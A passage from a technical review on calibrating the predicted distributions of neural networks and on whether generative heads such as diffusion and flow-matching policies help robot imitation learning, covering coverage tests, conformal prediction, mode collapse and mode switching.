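Hermans and colleagues measured how often this happened with the methods then in use. They used seven problems, including models of epidemics, star streams and gravitational waves, and training sets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each training-set size they trained five networks and measured highest-density coverage on at least 5,000 fresh pairs, at levels from 5% to 95%. Some of the methods fit only one observation at a time, so the researchers repeated the procedure for 300 observations. This took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for networks that handle every observation.

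Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with small training sets and with methods that concentrate their simulations on one observation. Hermans and colleagues suggest that these methods can reinforce their mistakes: if an early round wrongly excludes some values of y, later rounds simulate few of those values, leaving too little data to correct the error. Larger training sets did not guarantee adequate coverage.

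Averaging the distributions of five networks trained on the same data consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, though sometimes not by enough. Later work tried to prevent overconfidence during training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes a penalty that pushes networks towards calibrated or slightly too wide distributions. It also describes Bayesian neural networks, which need no penalty and so suit small simulation budgets.

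The 2021 experiments covered at most three unknowns and no diffusion or flow-matching models. Recent results for such models are mixed. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trained one flow-matching model per task on 30,000 simulations and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. Coverage was close to nominal on most tasks, slightly low on one, and clearly too low on another, where the model also had to generate 92 irrelevant noise coordinates. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) ran rank tests with 1,000 pairs and 500 samples per pair. Its method produced nearly uniform ranks on a Gaussian problem, but none of the methods it compared did so on wind-tunnel measurements. Both papers tested one coordinate at a time, so their good results do not rule out errors in how the coordinates vary together.

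In *CP4SBI*, Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) tested joint regions from normalizing flows and diffusion models on ten standard problems, with 10,000 simulations for each. On some of the problems, the models' own 90% regions did not have 90% coverage. A user therefore has reason to test such a model on their own problem, and often to correct it.

### Recalibration

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives a simple correction for targets that are single numbers. Let R(p) be the share of held-out cases whose PIT value is at most p, smoothed into a rising curve. The correction replaces the predicted cumulative distribution F(y) with R(F(y)). If targets fall below the predicted median in only 10% of cases, then R(0.5) = 0.1, and the corrected forecast puts 10% of the probability below the original median.

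In the square example, this correction gives the Gaussian head two peaks. Its PIT values cluster near 0.16 and 0.84, so R rises steeply there and the corrected distribution puts its probability one predicted standard deviation above and below zero, close to ±√x. This works because the error has almost the same shape at every input. R is a single curve for all inputs, so if half of them had only one answer, the correction would mix the two shapes and put false peaks in the one-answer forecasts. The uniform forecaster has R(p) = p, so the correction does not change it.

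Recalibrating each coordinate of a vector in this way leaves the relations between coordinates unchanged. Cabezas and colleagues tested a version for vectors that learns the correction from density levels and then resamples the head's own samples to match it. With diffusion models, it fell short of the stated coverage on all ten problems. It also cannot help the head with independent signs, because that head's density levels are already right.

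Some physicists use a single number, a temperature T, to widen or narrow the whole distribution. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025) applies this method to a distribution over ten unknowns. The usual form raises the density to the power 1/T and rescales it, so T > 1 corrects overconfidence. With several modes, it also changes how much probability each mode holds. If two peaks of equal width hold 90% and 10% of the probability, T = 2 makes each peak about 1.4 times as wide and changes the split to 75% and 25%.

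### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts the size of the predicted regions to guarantee their coverage, without changing the predicted distribution. It requires a score s(x, y) that is larger when y fits the prediction less well, such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The split version computes the scores of n held-out cases. For coverage of at least 1 - α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 - α) rounded up. The region for a new input contains every y whose score is at most q.

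Suppose that a mixture head for the square example has learned the exact distribution, and that its NLL on nine held-out cases is

-1.2, -1.0, -0.9, -0.7, -0.4, -0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.9.

For 80% coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q = 0.6. The region contains every y with a predicted density of at least e^(-0.6), or about 0.55. At x = 9 this gives two intervals, from -3.14 to -2.86 and from 2.86 to 3.14.

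If the new case comes from the same distribution as the nine held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. This guarantee holds for any head, though a badly trained one may produce very wide regions.

The 80% is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. With nine cases, the threshold's coverage varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

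### The choice of score

The score determines the shape of the region. Scoring by distance from the predicted mean always gives one interval centred on that mean, which would be 0 at x = 9. Scoring by NLL lets the region split into separate pieces, but only if the head provides a density and can represent the peaks.

For heads that only produce samples, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, score each target by its distance to the nearest of K samples. The region for a new input contains every point within distance q of any of K new samples. If the samples fall near +3 and -3, the region consists of short intervals around those values. In many dimensions it is a union of balls.

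This score works badly if the samples often miss a mode. If the mode at -3 holds 10% of the probability and the head draws ten samples, all ten miss it 35% of the time. About 3.5% of targets therefore lie in a mode without a sample, roughly 6 away from the nearest sample. A 95% region can leave out these targets and stay small, but a 99% region has to include most of them, so q jumps to about 6 and the region covers nearly the whole range. Drawing 50 samples reduces the share of such targets to about 0.05% and removes the problem.

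### Coverage at each input

The conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs, and coverage at a particular input can be far from that average even if the predicted distribution is exact. In the example with nine scores, the region at x = 9 contains the target with probability 91%. At x = 1 the true density is never above 0.71, so the region where it exceeds 0.55 is only a narrow band around each peak and contains the target with probability 47%.

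Using the rank of the NLL as the score, instead of the NLL itself, removes this fault. The rank is the share of the head's samples at the same x that have a lower NLL than the target. For an exact head, this share is uniformly distributed at every x, so one threshold gives the same coverage everywhere. Cabezas and colleagues call this approach CDF calibration, and it adds little computation because it reuses samples from the trained head. They also tried grouping similar inputs with a regression tree and computing a separate threshold for each group.

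They measured coverage at individual observations, using samples from the true distribution. With normalizing flows, their two methods came closest to the 90% target on eight of the ten problems, but a single threshold for all inputs did better on a model of predator and prey populations. With a fifth of the simulations, the tree did no better than the single threshold, probably because each group then contained too few held-out cases.

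No method can guarantee exact coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. When x is continuous, the held-out set will almost never contain another case with exactly the same x, so the distribution of y at that x could be anything without noticeably changing the data. Cabezas and colleagues cite proofs that any method must either use trivial regions, often infinitely large, or fall below the target at some inputs. A method can still guarantee coverage for groups of inputs. If the true distribution of y changes smoothly with x, it can also guarantee coverage at each input in the limit of large data.

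The average guarantee fails if the new cases and the held-out ones come from different distributions. In the square example, the Gaussian head's conformal regions would nearly always miss the true output if a user later encountered only inputs above 20. The guarantee can fail in the same way whenever the held-out cases come from a simulator and the new ones from the real world. Baattrup and colleagues have not tested their models' calibration on real collision data, and they consider such a test necessary before anyone uses the models in an experiment.

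Even where the guarantee holds, conformal prediction gives a region but not the distribution of probability inside it. If a head gives equal probability to two modes whose true probabilities are 90% and 10%, the region may have the right coverage, but half of the samples will land in the rarer mode. The Gaussian head still produces most of its samples between the modes, and a controller that acts on those samples will behave as it did before calibration.

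## Robot imitation as a test of generative heads

A well-known use of generative heads is in robots that learn from demonstrations. The network, called a policy, receives an observation, such as camera images and joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of future commands called an action chunk. The robot carries out some of these commands, observes again and re-plans. Engineers can count how often a policy completes its task, so they can directly test whether representing several modes helps in practice.

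### The case for diffusion policies

In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) popularised diffusion heads in robotics. One of their main arguments was that a diffusion head can represent the several ways people demonstrate a task. In their example, Push-T, the robot can often reach the far side of a T-shaped block from the left or the right. Their policy used both sides equally often and kept to one side within each attempt.

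"Diffusion Policy" reports an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier method across 15 tasks. The figure is relative, so a rise in success rate from 0.71 to 0.94 counts as a 32% improvement. In the Push-T task on a real robot, the diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 20% for a recurrent network with a Gaussian mixture head.

None of these comparisons isolates mode averaging. The three main baselines (the mixture network, an energy-based method and a method that picks from clusters of actions) can all represent several modes. They also used different backbones from the diffusion policy and controlled the robot by velocity rather than position. Chi and colleagues found that switching from velocity to position commands helped the diffusion policy and hurt two of the baselines. The improvement could therefore come from the backbone, the type of command or the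 longer action chunks.

### The same network with two heads

Pan and colleagues removed these differences in late 2025 by comparing flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both. To turn a flow-matching network into a regression policy, they replaced the noisy action with zeros, fixed the noise level and trained on squared error. They did this for three architectures and for π0, a large pretrained robot model.

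Flow matching led by more than 5% on only a few tasks, all of which needed high precision, such as Tool-Hang, which includes a tight insertion. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, and architecture mattered far more than the choice of head.

They also averaged the flow policy's own samples. For each observation, they drew 64 noise values, computed the resulting actions and executed the mean:

| Action executed | Tool-Hang | Push-T | Kitchen |
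|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sample with the noise fixed at zero | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the samples had often split between two sides of an obstacle, their mean would have pointed at the obstacle and the success rate would have collapsed. Since it did not collapse, the policy cannot have learned widely separated modes, at least where they would affect success, though the demonstrations may still contain them.

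Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations rarely pair nearly identical observations with different actions, because observations have many dimensions and the datasets are small. A network can then learn a function that jumps from one behaviour to another as the observation changes. In the square example, a large network with few examples can similarly fit +3 at one input and -3 at the next. In the Kitchen benchmark, people completed subtasks, such as opening the microwave, in different orders. Over 1,000 attempts, the regression policy produced about as many different orders as the flow policy.

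### Where the remaining advantage comes from

To find out why flow matching still led on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes two passes through one network and uses no randomness when it runs. Its training loss is

$$\lVert \pi(o,\,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert \pi(o,\;0.9\,a+0.1\,z)-a\rVert^2$$

where o is the observation, a the demonstrated action chunk and z Gaussian noise. (The network also receives a number that tells the passes apart.) When the robot runs, the first pass predicts an action from the observation alone. The second pass receives 0.9 times that prediction and corrects it.

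This minimal iterative policy (MIP) cannot represent a distribution, yet it matched flow matching on the hard tasks. Across four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark with language instructions, it averaged 92.7%, against 92.5% for flow matching and 90.6% for regression. MIP needed both the training noise and the extra pass. Noise alone did no better than regression, and the extra pass alone did worse.

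All these policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations. But when Pan and colleagues nudged the robot slightly off course, the actions of MIP and flow matching stayed closer to those that demonstrators had taken in similar states. Pan and colleagues could not explain why.

In the two-point example, with equally likely answers at +3 and -3, the best second pass outputs 3 tanh(243ŷ), where ŷ is the first prediction. It would leave a prediction of exactly 0 unchanged but move 0.01 to 2.95, pushing an average onto a nearby answer. A trained network may not do this, because its training inputs lie close to ±2.7 and almost never near 0.

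### What the deterministic demonstrations show

Pan and colleagues also removed the ambiguity from the data. They ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, recorded its actions as new demonstrations and trained both kinds of policy on them:

| Demonstrations from | Flow matching | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

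A deterministic demonstrator has one action for each observation, so the remaining gap of 0.08 cannot come from separate modes. The other 0.12, or 60% of the original gap, disappeared when deterministic demonstrations replaced the human ones. Pan and colleagues accept that hidden multimodality may have caused some of it. But the new demonstrations also lack people's varying pauses and small inaccuracies, and they come from a network much like the ones that learn from them, which probably makes them easier to fit. The 0.12 therefore does not measure how much separate modes matter.

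*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the size of the errors. A policy makes larger errors while reaching across a table than while inserting a peg, and a few errors are far larger than expected under a Gaussian. The gradient of squared error grows with the error, so large errors dominate training. In flow matching, the network also receives a noisy copy of the target action, which spreads the gradient more evenly at low noise levels.

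Their alternative predicts an action and a scale σ in one pass, and trains on the likelihood of a Student's t distribution. For an error r with d coordinates, the gradient with respect to the action is

$$\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{c+1}{c+\lVert r\rVert^2/(d\,\sigma^2)}$$

where c is a constant. Once an error is much larger than σ, making it larger still reduces its pull. On nine tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, averaged over the last ten checkpoints, the success rates were:

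| Backbone | Diffusion | Squared error | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 84.7% | 72.3% | 85.6% |
| Transformer | 84.1% | 74.6% | 82.9% |

A Student's t distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two routes around an obstacle. Its success is strong evidence that doing well on these benchmarks does not require separate modes. It also suggests a second explanation for the narrowing from 0.20 to 0.08, which is that a deterministic demonstrator removes much of the irregular human variation that squared error handles badly.

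### Tasks with a real choice

Other researchers have built tasks in which averaging must fail. Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, used a two-dimensional task in which the policy has to reach a goal beyond an obstacle. The 400 demonstrations followed one or more routes. Yang compared a head trained on absolute error with five heads that sample, including diffusion, flow matching and an autoregressive head:

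| Demonstrations | Gain in success from sampling |
|---|---|
| One route | -0.03 |
| Two routes, nothing in the observation indicates which | +0.72 |
| Two routes, and the path midway between them also works | -0.04 |
| Two routes, small difference in starting position indicates which | +0.13 |
| Two routes, larger difference in starting position | -0.06 |

The +0.72 estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.32 to 0.93, but the pattern fits the theory. Sampling helps when the observation leaves several possible answers and their average is not a valid one.

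The pattern did not carry over to other tasks. Yang predicted the gain from each dataset's measured multimodality, and the predictions missed on all six Robomimic datasets and two other tasks. The baselines are also a weak point. Yang's diffusion head never completed all four Kitchen subtasks, while the checkpoint Chi and colleagues released did so in all 50 attempts on the same computer. The released policy had a different backbone, sent absolute positions and trained for longer. Yang therefore claims only that the new method beats one particular baseline on Kitchen.

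Mazza, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, measured how often similar observations lead to different actions in standard datasets. They grouped demonstrations with similar observations, clustered the actions that followed and counted the clusters. For chunks of 30 steps, the average count was 1.01 for Push-T, 1.03 for LIBERO and 1.23 for Kitchen. It was 2.27 in their own dataset, where a surgical robot could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Regression was competitive on the standard datasets but never succeeded on the tissue task.

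A low average number of modes can hide a few important moments. If 5% of observations have two modes and the rest have one, the average is 1.05, but a wrong action at one of the two-mode observations can make the robot's whole attempt fail.

They also tested four synthetic navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 routes. Regression failed on all of them, but averaging does unusually badly on these tasks because the policy received one image and then moved for 60 steps without another. Generative policies found nearly all the routes, but on the two tasks with 16 routes they succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts because many samples fell between the routes. The learned map from noise to actions was much less steep on these two tasks than on the others.

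Because choices are rare, Jia and colleagues add randomness only where a policy needs it. A standard flow-matching policy starts from pure noise, but theirs starts from a blend of noise and the robot's recent actions. A small network sets the share of noise, and a training penalty raises that share where similar histories led to different futures. A larger share of noise means more denoising steps. In one task, a robot picks up either a carrot or a daikon with a mango between them, so an average of the two movements would lead to the mango. Over four real tasks, their policy took about 5 milliseconds per plan instead of 28 and had a higher average success rate than flow matching. They ran only ten attempts per policy on two of those tasks, so the gain in success is uncertain.

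### Modes that disappear during training

A diffusion head can represent several modes, but training does not always preserve them. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a T block that started 180 degrees from its target, so turning it either way was equally good. The researchers put each demonstration and its mirror image in the same training batch, which kept the two directions exactly balanced.

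Ten separately trained diffusion policies each made 50 attempts. On average, 97.6% of a policy's attempts went in its more common direction, and eight policies always went the same way. The more common direction differed between training runs, so the task itself did not favour either.

To check whether the sampler was at fault, Zhang and colleagues computed the best possible denoiser directly from the demonstrations and ran the same sampling steps with it. The samples went in both directions about equally often. The trained network responded too weakly to its noisy input. When they moved that input along the line between the two modes, the best denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 and the trained network's by 0.24.

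They attribute this to the random pairing of actions and noise. Robot actions have few dimensions, so noisy copies of two different actions overlap, and the network must learn exactly how to separate them as the noise falls. The loss may contribute too, because training these policies to predict the noise gives little weight to the noise levels at which a sample settles into one mode.

Their remedy pairs each action in a batch with a nearby noise value, choosing the pairs that minimise the total distance. Different modes then tend to receive different regions of noise, without any labels. The results on five tasks with two modes were as follows, where the score is coverage of the target area for Push-T and success for the others:

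| Task | Preferred mode, standard | Preferred mode, matched noise | Score, standard | Score, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 98% | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack Blocks | 97% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| Place Bread | 96% | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching restored the missing mode in every case but rarely improved the score. On a simulated task with four modes, it recovered one that standard training had lost, but only 40% of the attempts in that mode succeeded. Matching also does not guarantee that the modes appear in the correct proportions, because it runs across a batch of different observations. The noise paired with any one observation is therefore no longer standard Gaussian, although the sampler still draws standard Gaussian noise.

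Given these results, the training rather than the demonstrations may explain why all the samples went to one side in Pan and colleagues' Push-T experiments. The low cluster counts from Mazza and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations were responsible, and both explanations can hold at once. Chi and colleagues had found samples on both sides with their policy, so the outcome probably also depends on the details of training. Zhang and colleagues found that the imbalance grew as training continued, and Jia and colleagues saw flow matching drift towards one mode after long training or with few demonstrations.

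### Keeping to one route

A policy can predict the exact conditional distribution at every step and still fail. Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle that it can pass on either side, and it re-plans four times before it has to turn. If each plan independently samples a side with equal probability, all four agree only one time in eight. Otherwise, the robot steers one way and then the other, and may hit the obstacle. Each plan is a valid sample, so a calibration test on single predictions would not detect the problem.

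The cause is the same as for the target whose two signs must agree. A demonstrator who chooses the left side keeps to it, and that choice links all the actions in the demonstration. The policy sees only the current observation, so it samples each plan without knowing the previous choice. *IntentVLA* (2026) calls the result mode switching. If the modes have probabilities p_k, two independent plans differ with probability

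$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

which is 50% for two equal routes and 18% for a split of 90 to 10. The danger lasts until the robot has moved far enough to one side for the observation to reveal the choice. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a driving policy with a similar weakness. It could express both left and right turns but was inconsistent in city traffic when it had no route to follow.

Frequent re-planning has the opposite effect on a policy that averages. In an obstacle-avoidance task, Yang's squared-error policy and MIP never succeeded when they re-planned every ten steps and always succeeded when they re-planned every two. The likely reason is that a small drift to one side indicates which side to take, and a policy can follow that drift if it re-plans soon enough. Because the number of steps between plans can reverse a comparison of heads, Yang recommends that papers report that number. Chi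 and colleagues found that eight steps worked best for most of their tasks, because longer intervals made the robot slow to react.

A robot can carry a choice from one plan to the next in several ways. *IntentVLA* gives the network recent images so it can infer which route the robot has begun. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the starting noise of successive plans related. In the two-point example, any positive starting value leads to +3, so reusing the noise would give the same answer. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot samples several plans, compares their predicted consequences and follows one plan for as long as the predictions agree.

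*WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim et al., 2026) starts each new plan from the previous action chunk, or from an earlier forecast of the current one, plus noise. Reducing the noise increases commitment and reduces variety. With nine denoising steps, both versions raised success on all 13 simulated tasks, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Much of this gain may not come from commitment, because starting near the answer also makes the denoising path straighter and easier to learn.

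Yang's own output head makes the choice once per attempt. It clusters the demonstrated paths without labels, learns where they branch, draws one cluster at the first branching point and gives that choice to the network for the rest of the attempt. It completed all four Kitchen subtasks in 45% of attempts, against 29% for the strongest baseline, which picks a new cluster of actions for every plan. But when Yang put an unseen wall across a route, every sampling head, including this one, succeeded in only 33% to 48% of attempts. A random choice between two routes would give roughly the same rate, so a robot that keeps to its route also needs a way to detect when the route is blocked.

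### One good action or the true probabilities

A controller needs only one action that works. If both sides of an obstacle are safe, a policy that always goes left succeeds as often as one that goes left half the time, and it doesn't switch between sides. One of the generative policies that Mazza and colleagues trained lost all but one mode and still succeeded in 85% of attempts. For control, the most probable mode is a better choice than a random sample, because a rare mode may come from a few clumsy demonstrations.

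Success rates therefore cannot show whether a head's probabilities are right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a policy that turned the T one way 98% of the time scored as well as one that split its attempts 65 to 35, although the demonstrations were balanced. Checking the probabilities requires running the policy many times from the same observation and comparing how often it takes each route with how often the demonstrators did. Even a perfect match would only mean that the policy reproduces those demonstrators' habits, which may not be the best way to act.

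Probabilities matter when a controller has to predict something it does not choose. An automated car approaching a junction needs an estimate of how likely another driver is to turn across its path, and a head that always predicts the more common manoeuvre would hide the dangerous one. The car's planner can take the whole distribution over the other driver's actions as input and still commit to one path for the car.
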